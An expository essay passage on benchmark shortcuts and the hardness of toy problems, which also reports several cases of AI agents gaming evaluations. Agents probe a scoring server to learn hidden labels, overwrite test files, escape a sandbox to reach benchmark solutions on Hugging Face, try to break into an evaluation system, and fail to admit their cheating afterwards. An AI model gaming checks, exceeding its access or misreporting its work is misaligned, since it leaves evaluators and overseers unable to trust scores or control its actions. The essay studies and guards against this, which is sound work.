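Wen and colleagues had also built two other tasks, judging whether answers to maths and programming problems were correct. They tried to remove obvious clues. For the programming task, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty and collected solutions from several language models, so that no single model's style would dominate. The agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. They also wrote and ran tests for the programs. On the maths task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. None of these methods needed the weak model's labels or the strong model's abilities, so they made no progress on the problem of supervision.

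Other shortcuts used the scoring system. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get a PGR back each time. Since every question had only two answers, an agent could change one prediction and see from the score which answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

They also trained the same method repeatedly from different random starting points, kept the version with the best score and built on it. This can raise the score without improving the method. As a hypothetical example, if accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the best of 20 runs will score about 2.8 points above average. If the gap to recover is 20 points, that adds 0.14 to the PGR.

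Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

A common check for shortcuts is to test a method on data that differ from the training data. This check failed to expose the clues in the maths and programming tasks because the harder test questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore had the agents search for methods on the chat task, which was more resistant to hacking, and then tested those methods on the other two tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method worked on both tasks. Another worked on maths but failed on programming, where the strong model's first guesses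 were much less accurate.

The transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had used the chat test set for feedback throughout their search. The best method must have relied on something the three tasks share. But when Wen and colleagues tried the unreliable-witness method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to get the larger model's opinion of each reply.

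In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit that used long conversations.

### Do stronger models find more shortcuts?

The evidence is mixed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more.

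The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran security tests that ask models to find flags, but it didn't find that more capable models tried to cheat consistently more often. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 per cent. AISI's rates count attempts, whereas the CAISI table counts successes, so the figures aren't comparable.

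A few shortcuts can make a result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR's estimate depended on how it treated those runs:

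| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Excluding the doubtful runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

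Even if stronger models don't cheat more often, their attempts can extend to systems outside the task. AISI describes a misconfigured challenge that was impossible to solve, much like the one o1-preview faced in 2024. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, but the attempt failed and set off a security alert. In another 2026 test, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they reached the solutions to the benchmark they were working on. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations.

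Telling a model what it may not do is not enough to stop it. AISI's challenges had stated rules, but models sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked them afterwards, they didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so AISI still relies on reading transcripts, by hand and with an automated monitor.

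Rules may still reduce cheating. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often cheating occurs, but neither METR nor AISI reports running the same tasks with and without a description of the intended route. CAISI's new instructions had the more modest benefit of reducing false alarms from its AI reviewers. With a written rule, a reviewer can mark a violation as a failure without guessing what the designer wanted.

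## Showing that the difficulty is real: reductions, known algorithms and noise

Wen and colleagues tried to remove the obvious clues from their tasks, but their agents found others. It would help to know in advance that a problem has no fast solution, but theorists can almost never prove this. They can instead show that whole families of known algorithms fail on the problem, or that a fast solution would also solve some other problem on which many people have made no progress.

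### Hard on which instances?

Most hardness results concern the worst case. In 3-SAT, for example, a formula lists conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₅ is false or x₉ is true", and the solver must decide whether some choice of values meets them all. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, every polynomial-time algorithm gets some formulas wrong.

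A designer may not generate those formulas. Large random formulas change abruptly from solvable to unsolvable at about 4.27 conditions per variable. Suppose a designer generates formulas with 1,000 variables, half of them with 3,000 conditions and half with 6,000. Nearly all the short formulas have a solution and almost none of the long ones do, so a program can almost always tell whether a formula is solvable just by counting its conditions.

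Drawing every formula near the 4.27 mark would stop this, but then the designer might not know the answers either. A planted problem avoids that because the designer hides a known structure in a random object. In the planted clique problem, the object is a graph with n vertices in which each pair has a 50 per cent chance of an edge. The designer picks k vertices and joins them all to one another to form a clique, which the solver has to find.

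With n = 1 million, a random graph practically never contains a clique of 40 vertices by chance (the general limit is about 2 log₂ n). Checking every set of 40 vertices would therefore reveal a planted clique of 100, but there are about 10¹⁹² such sets. A planted clique of 10,000 is much easier to find. An ordinary vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to the clique adds about 5,000, so the solver can pick out the vertices with the most neighbours. Belonging to a clique of 100 adds only about 50, which is far too few to notice against the ordinary variation.

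According to *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021), all known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be at least proportional to √n, which is 1,000 here. When k is between about 40 and 1,000, finding the clique seems possible in principle but not in practice. Nobody knows how to derive this from the assumption that P ≠ NP, because that assumption only implies that some instances are hard.

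### A hidden parity

Noise can matter as much as size. Suppose the secret is a string of 100 bits, and the solver gets equations that each give the parity (odd or even) of the sum of a random selection of those bits. With only three bits, the equations might be:

- s₁ + s₂ is odd
- s₂ + s₃ is even
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even

Subtracting the first equation from the third shows that s₃ is odd, so it is 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 0. This method is Gaussian elimination, and for a 100-bit secret it takes about 100³ = 10⁶ steps. Trying every possible secret would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, guesses.

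Now suppose that 10 per cent of the equations are wrong. The solver uses 100 equations at a time, and one wrong equation normally ruins the answer. All 100 are right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the solver can keep trying different sets. Only about 29 per cent of random sets contain enough information to determine the secret, so finding a set that is both error-free and sufficient takes about 130,000 tries. That is about 10¹¹ steps, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer. The solver can recognise the right answer by checking it on 200 other equations, because the true secret agrees with about 180 of them and a wrong one with about 100.

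With 1,000 bits, the same method is hopeless. This table shows how the number of bits and the share of wrong equations combine:

| Secret bits | Wrong equations | Chance that a chosen set is all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

The difficulty depends roughly on how many wrong equations the solver should expect in a set. That number is 10 for 100 bits with 10 per cent noise and also for 1,000 bits with 1 per cent, and repetition works in both cases. At 100 wrong equations per set, repetition would take more than 10⁴⁵ tries. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but no known method runs in polynomial time. A designer who cites the difficulty of noisy parity but uses only 100 bits has therefore set an easy problem.

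### Testing a whole family of algorithms

One method's failure is little evidence that others will fail, so theorists try to rule out many methods at once. One family is statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual equations and can only query averages over all the data. Each answer may contain a small error. Much of ordinary machine learning works roughly this way.

These algorithms fail on parity even without noise. A guess with 99 of the 100 bits right agrees with half of the equations, because the wrong bit appears in half of them and changes the answer each time. A guess with every bit wrong also agrees with half. The averages therefore don't show whether a solver is getting closer.

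Another family uses low-degree polynomials. For a graph, each pair of vertices becomes a variable that is 1 if they share an edge and 0 if they don't. The number of edges is then a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. To measure how well a polynomial f separates planted graphs from purely random ones, theorists calculate

(average of f on planted graphs − average of f on random graphs) / standard deviation of f on random graphs.

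The low-degree advantage is the largest value that any polynomial up to a given degree can reach. Planting a clique of k vertices in a random graph of n vertices adds about k²/4 edges, and the standard deviation of the number of edges is about 0.35n. The edge count alone therefore gives a value of about 0.7k²/n, the ratio of the two. For n = 1 million, this is 70 when k = 10,000 but only 0.007 when k = 100. The value passes 1 at k ≈ 1,200, close to the √n limit of the best known algorithms (here 1,000).

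Polynomials whose degree grows like log n can do much more than count edges. Under some technical conditions, they include all methods that use the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the data. For cliques much smaller than √n, their advantage stays small too. As Zadik and colleagues point out, the best known algorithms for a surprisingly wide range of statistical problems belong to families like these, so theorists usually take the failure of a whole family as strong evidence that the problem is hard.

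### Algebraic methods that beat the prediction

Low-degree polynomials and statistical queries both fail on parity without noise, yet Gaussian elimination solves it almost immediately, so the failure of those methods doesn't guarantee that a problem is hard. Researchers often dismissed this as a special case because every known exception involved linear equations, but Zadik and colleagues found one that didn't.

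Zadik and colleagues studied a problem with a hidden direction u in d dimensions. Each sample lies exactly one unit forwards or backwards along u and is random in every other direction. The solver has to find u and the sign of each sample. Earlier polynomial-time methods needed about d² samples, and results on low-degree polynomials suggested that no such method could do much better. Zadik and colleagues needed only d + 1. For d = 100, that is 101 samples instead of roughly 10,000.

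An invented example in two dimensions shows how it works. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the solver sees the samples

z₁ = (0.2, 1.1), z₂ = (−2.2, 0.4), z₃ = (1.4, 0.2).

Three vectors in a plane always have some combination that cancels out, and here it is −z₁ + 1.5z₂ + 2.5z₃ = 0. The distances along u must cancel in the same way, so the unknown signs satisfy

−x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 2.5x₃ = 0.

Each sign is 1 or −1, and the only solutions are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). Given the signs, the solver can find u from linear equations.

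With d = 100, there are 2¹⁰¹ combinations of signs. Zadik and colleagues avoid trying them all by constructing a lattice in which the right signs correspond to an unusually short vector. A lattice is the grid of points formed by whole-number combinations of some given vectors. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which searches for short vectors in a lattice, finds this one in polynomial time.

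This method is brittle because it depends on every sample being exactly one unit along u. A little noise in those distances breaks it. The version that Zadik and colleagues analyse also keeps billions of binary digits of each coefficient when d = 100, so rounding the samples to normal computer precision alone might break it.

It isn't obvious in advance which problems have the kind of noise that protects them. The samples in this problem contain plenty of randomness, but none of it is along u, where it would have offered protection. Zadik and colleagues add that the planted clique problem is in some sense noiseless too. If someone redrew 1 per cent of the pairs at random, a clique of 100 would lose about 25 of its 4,950 edges and no longer be a clique. They have no particular reason to think that LLL can find planted cliques, but they see less reason to trust the low-degree evidence for planted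 clique than for the problem of finding a dense group of vertices with some edges missing.

In 2018, Hopkins tried to state when the failure of low-degree polynomials shows that a problem is hard. His low-degree conjecture covered problems in which the planted structure has no preferred labelling. It implied that if low-degree polynomials fail on such a problem, every polynomial-time test fails once independent noise is added to every part of the data. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a broader version with an algorithm that takes about n^(log n) steps, somewhat more than polynomial time.

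In July 2026, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the polynomial-time version. It constructs graphs in which every small set of edges looks exactly like a series of coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage in telling them from random graphs. But the edges of these planted graphs follow a hidden algebraic rule. Mao's test takes a small part of the table of edges, multiplies some of its entries together, and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether any column of the result is a sum of others. This almost never happens in a random graph. In a planted graph, it happens even after noise changes a small fixed share of the edges, because the noise leaves enough columns untouched. Repeated elimination on 100-bit parity succeeds for much the same reason.

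Both counterexamples are artificial, and Buhai and colleagues still think a vanishing advantage can count as evidence of hardness. But noise doesn't always remove algebraic shortcuts, so a designer whose instances have algebraic structure should try algebraic attacks separately.

### Hardness by reduction

A reduction shows that a fast way to solve one problem would also give a fast way to solve a second. ARC used a reduction that turns any ordinary circuit into a reversible one to explain why its conjecture about reversible circuits allows some errors. Evidence from a reduction covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, but it is only as reliable as the belief that the second problem is hard.

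Noisy parity has a simple reduction from any secret to a random one. Suppose a solver works only on typical secrets, and the real secret is 011. Someone who doesn't know the secret can choose a random string, such as 110, and work out how adding it to the secret would change each equation. The equation "s₂ + s₃ is even" becomes "s₂ + s₃ is odd", because 110 has a single 1 in those two positions. The equations now describe the secret 101, which is random, so the solver can find it, and subtracting 110 gives back 011. So no secret is harder than a typical one, and a designer who draws a secret at random has only a tiny chance of getting an easy one.

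Such reductions are rare for random problems, because the translated instances must have exactly the right distribution. Buhai and colleagues give the example of random 4-SAT. Nobody knows how to turn the task of proving that these formulas have no solution into the same task for random 3-SAT at comparable densities, although the worst-case translation is a textbook exercise.

The hidden-direction problem does have a strong reduction once there is enough noise along u. Solving it would then mean solving certain lattice problems in the worst case, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. That belief has needed more care since November 2026, when Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some problems about module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment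 of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack exploits this structure, and Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without it. Even against current module-lattice standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

### When an assumption falls

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers used it to show that many other algorithms were close to the best possible. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes, apart from a polynomial factor,

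2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described a simpler one a month later.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables and doesn't fall to 0.5 until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so the refutation doesn't make any practical instance easier, though it removes the basis for a great many theorems.

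ETH wasn't the only such assumption to fall. In 3SUM, the solver has to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, and theorists believed that this took about n² steps. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if constant factors are ignored. The table lists what happened to several kinds of hardness claim:

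| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT (P ≠ NP) | Open |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps (ETH) | False |
| Finding a clique of k vertices takes about n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent | No longer supported by ETH |
| Subset Sum takes about 2^(n/2) steps, and Traveling Salesman about 2ⁿ | Still the best known |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | False |
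| Finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps | False, n^2.9995 is enough |
| The Unique Games Conjecture, on the hardness of approximation | Proved |

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow stresses that a claim derived from ETH can still be true if ETH is false. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every NP problem. Translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT, for example, adds too many variables for the algorithm to help. If a translation turned 100 items into 10,000 variables, even a search that took 2^(n/10) steps for n variables would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2⁵⁰ that the best direct method takes.

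The assumptions behind ARC's toy problems mostly concern polynomial time, so this refutation doesn't affect them. They include the assumption that NP and coNP differ, and the assumption that one-way functions exist, which is used to show that no efficient defender can win the backdoor game for general circuits. The refutation doesn't affect the planted clique problem either. Nobody had assumed that problem was exponentially hard, because checking every set of about 2 log₂ n vertices takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Cryptographic assumptions can still fail in other ways. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography used online.

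These failures are also evidence about how much to trust an assumption. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed several such assumptions. He believed P ≠ NP because many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and because such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP quickly. For the hardness of 3SUM, he had only the failed attempts and some 15 to 20 equivalent problems. He now suggests assuming only that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, and that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^c) for some c between 0 and 1. A designer can likewise rely on the weakest assumption that still makes the problem hard.

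Human researchers' long failure to solve a problem is now weaker evidence that the problem is hard. In early October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in a single night. But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it tried. The AI's failures could also be useful evidence of difficulty if they were public. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI developers to report which cryptographic systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt.

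### Too hard for any explanation

Evidence that a problem is hard applies to the intended solution as much as to shortcuts. If no fast algorithm can find a 1,000-bit secret from noisy equations, then no fast method of looking for explanations can either, so the designer has to give the solver something more than the equations.

The designer could use the secret to build a neural network that predicts the parity of any selection of bits. A solver who could read the secret off the weights would have explained the network. But if the network's answers contain no errors, the solver can ask it for slightly more than 1,000 parities and recover the secret by Gaussian elimination, without looking at the weights. The designer could prevent the solver from getting these answers by obfuscating or withholding parts of the network, but this may also hide the explanation.

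Other problems lack the information that any solver would need. Zadik and colleagues proved that with d − 1 samples, no method can guarantee finding the hidden direction with a probability above one half, however much computing power it has. Suppose the solver in the two-dimensional example has only one sample, z₁ = (0.2, 1.1), and is even told that its sign is positive. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.28, 0.96) both fit, and nothing in the data favours either. A planted clique of 20 vertices in a graph with a million would likewise be impossible to distinguish from the many cliques of that size that arise by chance.

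A designer can check for this fault by giving a test solver the intended explanation and seeing whether it helps. In noisy parity with 10 per cent of the equations wrong, the true secret correctly predicts 90 per cent of new equations, while a wrong guess predicts half. If half of the equations are wrong, the true secret also predicts only half, so the score can't be used to tell a correct explanation from a false one.

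## Testing a toy problem and judging a claimed solution

A designer who can't prove that a toy problem is hard can still look for shortcuts before anyone tries to solve it. The makers of published benchmarks often don't look hard enough. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular benchmarks for AI agents against two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designer wants to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer accepts a result if and only if the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated task validity, and seven violated outcome validity.

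The resulting errors made some scores too high and others too low. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Those tasks asked for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer checked only that the agent had left everything unchanged. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, so a leading agent scored 28 percentage points too low.

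An invented example shows how to look for such faults in a toy problem. Suppose a designer trains 200 small neural networks. Each reads a list of 40 bits and answers whether it contains more 1s than 0s. Half of the networks also have a planted rule that makes them give the wrong answer if 20 of the bits match a secret pattern, which is different for each network. Otherwise the networks make no mistakes. The solver gets the networks' weights, some labelled networks to practise on, and up to 1,000 runs of each network. It ranks the networks by how likely they are to have the rule, and its score is the AUC of that ranking.

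### Step 1: write down the intended route

Before testing anything, the designer writes down how a solver should find the rule and what would show that it had done so. In the example, the solver should find the neurons that respond to the pattern, and the evidence is that cutting those neurons' connections removes the wrong answers without changing the others. The description is too vague if two colleagues read it and disagree about whether some method would count.

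Without such a record, the designer has to decide what counts after seeing a solution, and can easily be swayed by liking or disliking it. Many designers don't keep one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers discussed whether the benchmark measured what its makers wanted, and that nearly all had at least one weakness.

### Step 2: try the cheapest solvers

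Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint. In 1903, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan warned against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machine learning, that a system should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut can explain its score.

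The designer therefore runs the crudest methods first. Any that clearly beats guessing needs an explanation. The invented results are:

| Cheap solver | AUC at first | AUC after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Give every network the same score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Run 1,000 random lists and look for a wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use only the last layer's weights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Copy the label of the most similar practice network | 0.69 | 0.48 |
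| Measure the overall size (norm) of the weights | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Brute force would find every rule, but it would take 2⁴⁰ runs, or about a trillion.

The norm averages 20.0 in the clean networks and 21.8 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The designer had taught the rule by giving half of the networks extra training, which made their weights grow. To fix this, the designer gives each clean network the same amount of extra training on lists with a secret pattern, but with the right answers. The averages become 21.7 and 21.8, and the AUC falls to 0.53. With 100 networks in each half, chance alone typically moves the AUC of a useless test about 0.04 away from 0.5, so an AUC of 0.53 is no longer evidence of a clue.

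If the solvers are AI agents, the low-effort methods tried on the problem should include attacking the scorer. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the files containing the tests, even though they were in a password-protected archive. Replacing each test with one that always passes gave a score of 100 per cent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) uses coding agents to automate the search for such exploits. On most of the ten benchmarks it examined, the agents found ways to get nearly perfect scores without solving any task.

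### Step 3: include a solver that follows the intended route

Solvers that use little compute also fail on impossible problems, so their failure is a good sign only if the intended method works. In the example, the designer writes a reference solver. For each neuron, it sets every bit to the value that the neuron's weights favour, runs the network on the resulting list, and checks the output. If the neuron responds to the secret pattern, the list will contain that pattern and the output will be wrong.

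This finds the rule in 90 of the 100 planted networks and raises no false alarms, which gives an AUC of 0.95. It misses the other ten because their rule is spread over several neurons. If the reference solver had scored 0.52, the designer would have had no reason to think the contest rewarded explanations.

As a related check, Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver that completes each task correctly, to show that the task is set up properly. They also suggest looking for odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing tasks that should be easy, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

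Many of ARC's problems have no reference solver, because the goal is to find one. The designer can still build a few instances by hand, give a test solver their explanations, and see whether its score improves.

### Step 4: replace one quantity by its true value

When a low-compute method fails, a better version might still succeed. *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* (trim_qewas, 2026) recommends replacing one estimated quantity with its true value and seeing how much the score improves, the same test already described for formulas in ARC's estimation contest.

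trim_qewas had spent three working sessions comparing approximations of one correction before trying this. A perfect correction turned out to improve the score by only about 3 per cent, so none of the approximations had been worth the effort. Each such test took about 15 minutes.

In the example, the repaired norm test may fail only because norms vary between training runs. A cleverer solver might predict this variation and subtract it. To see how much that could help, the designer trains a twin of each network from the same starting weights but without the rule, then subtracts the twin's norm from the network's. The difference averages 0 for clean networks and 0.1 for planted ones, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the AUC is 0.58. The norm may contain a faint trace of the rule, but too little to build a good solver on. An AUC of 0.85 would have meant that the repair had only hidden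 the clue.

This kind of test needs checks of its own. With nothing replaced, it should reproduce the original score, and with everything replaced, it should give a perfect one. One of trim_qewas's tests should have had no error but had 1.89 per cent, which revealed a bug. Another check is to insert a value from a different network, which shouldn't improve the score. About half of the remaining gains failed this check.

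The true value isn't always the best one, either. When trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances with the true ones, the answers became 8.5 times worse, because errors elsewhere in the method had been cancelling the errors in the variances. Substituting true values therefore gives a reliable limit only for methods whose other parts can adjust to the change.

### Step 5: draw fresh instances from a changed generator

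New instances from the same generator usually contain the same clues. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes moved.

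In the example, the designer makes 200 more networks with a different training program and patterns of 18 to 22 bits. The reference solver finds 82 of the 100 rules, and its AUC is 0.91. If the AUC had fallen to 0.5, it would have meant that even the intended solver relied on an accidental feature of the first training program.

Changing the generator can also show how unusual the original problem was. trim_qewas found that adding a constant bias of 0.15 to each neuron's input in the estimation contest's networks cut the error to about a sixth. Ordinary networks usually have biases, so methods may rank differently on them.

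Another approach is to edit existing instances. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend small changes that reverse the right answer while leaving most accidental clues in place. For example, they took a true description of a photograph of two dogs facing each other and changed "two" to "three". Leading models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the edited instances. Making about 1,000 edits took one person roughly a week.

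The designer in the example could take a planted network and cut the connections of the neuron that the reference solver found. This removes the rule but hardly changes the norm. A norm test would give the original and edited networks almost the same score, so it could rarely classify both correctly. Such pairs would have exposed the original shortcut even if the designer had never thought of measuring norms. But they can't be used to judge the reference solver, because it was used to pick the neurons.

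Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while making the edits, since this would tailor the test to that model's faults. They also point out that failing a contrast set shows that a solver lacks the intended ability, but passing doesn't show that it has it. The solver may be using a clue that nobody edited.

### Step 6: vary the size

A toy problem stands in for a larger one, so the designer needs to know which methods stay affordable as it grows. In the example, random lists contain a pattern of k bits once in 2ᵏ tries on average. The reference solver needs one run per neuron, and the designer gives each network four neurons for every bit of the pattern:

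| Bits in the pattern | Runs needed by sampling, on average | Runs needed by the reference solver |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 80 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 120 |

With four bits, sampling takes as little computation as looking inside the network, so a contest at that size would have been a poor test of the value of explanations. If the computation needed by the reference solver had also doubled with every bit, the intended method would have been no more useful than sampling on large networks. In the estimation contest, the best kind of method also depended on the size and shape of the networks.

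### Step 7: read how the solutions work

The first six steps test only the methods the designer thought of. Judging other people's solutions requires reading them, and recent benchmarks for AI agents do this on a large scale. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, used a language model to help examine all 1,300 runs and give each a suspicion score. Honest work scores about 0, a first suspicious step such as probing the scorer about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work at least 0.85.

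*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, has a clearer rule. It counts a run as an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its commands show the purpose. Reusing public code is allowed. The agent's written reasoning can support the verdict but isn't required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. As at CAISI, people confirmed the cases that language models had found. *OWE-Bench* also includes 11 published borderline cases that were not counted, so that others can disagree.

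It helps if the solver's own code doesn't produce the score. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent calculates each result on data the solver never sees, and another looks for signs of gaming. An entrant in the estimation contest used a second language model as an auditor. According to jamesrahenry, the auditor caught GPT 5.5 fitting a program to the public test cases, and the entrant then banned the model from generating its own tests.

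In the invented contest, suppose someone submits a program with an AUC of 0.99. This beats the reference solver's 0.95, which is a good reason to read the program. The program never opens the weights. It starts with a random list of bits, changes one bit at a time, and keeps any change that pushes the network's output towards the wrong answer. When it gets stuck, it starts again. This works because the output shifts slightly when only part of the pattern matches, so the program can find the rest step by step. It finds 98 of the 100 patterns within the permitted 1,000 runs.

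### Repair, accept or drop

Judged by the record from step 1, this program didn't take the intended route, because it can't identify which neurons implement the rule. The designer's next step depends on whether hidden rules in larger models would also become detectable when part of the trigger is present.

If they would, the designer should accept the solution. It finds hidden rules with little effort, and it shows that this task doesn't require an explanation of the network. A designer who still wants explanations needs to ask for something else, such as the neurons.

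If a larger model might give no such warning, the designer can repair the problem. The designer could train all 200 networks further on lists that match 19 of the 20 bits, with the right answers, so that the output changes only when all 20 match. The designer then has to repeat the earlier steps, because a repair can introduce new clues. If the bit-changing program's AUC falls to 0.54 while the reference solver still finds 88 rules, for an AUC of 0.94, the repair has removed the shortcut and kept the problem solvable. If both fall to 0.5, the designer has only made the problem harder.

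Dropping the problem makes sense if no training method removes the warning, or if the reference solver also relies on the warning. In either case, the score can't distinguish between the two routes.

Repairing real benchmarks can work well. CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that CAISI later used, had a scorer that detected one type of attack by looking for the command SLEEP in the database's log. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran the command. Zhu and colleagues report that fixing the benchmark's faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, repeated patching reduced the share of tasks that an agent could hack from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent on four benchmarks. Two had no known exploits left after at most three rounds. But none of the four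 had fatal design flaws, so this result doesn't justify continuing to patch a benchmark whose basic design is at fault.

### Does patching move the goal?

The case for patching a toy problem is that nobody states one perfectly the first time. ARC's early conjectures failed in ways that showed what a better conjecture would need, and giving up after the first shortcut would waste that information.

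The objection is that a designer who patches the problem after every solution ends up defining the goal as whatever nobody has solved yet, so no success could count as progress. Some published advice makes this more likely. Geirhos and colleagues say that most current models should struggle with a good test on changed data, and that tests will have to evolve along with the models. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses with limited time, but it also guarantees that most current models will do badly on the newest test.

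Their own example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense designed to avoid the loopholes of the Turing test. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers examined the test and found more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen. The shortcuts were independent evidence that the test was faulty, which high scores alone would not have shown.

Gardner and colleagues partly answer the objection by suggesting that designers publish contrast sets with the dataset, which commits them in advance to what they will accept as a solution. Later patches need a better justification than that someone solved the problem, and two requirements seem fair. The designer should be able to name a feature that the shortcut relies on and that the larger problem may lack, and the reference solver should keep most of its score. The extra training on near-matches meets both.

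ARC could meet the first requirement when it revised its conjecture, but not the second, because nobody has a verifier that works in the intended way. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic anomaly detection also lacks a generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and they hope that a standard collection of examples will make up for this. Changing the examples would then also change what the term means. Designers can at least keep the old versions and report scores on all of them, so others can see whether a new version removed a shortcut or just replaced a problem that someone had solved.
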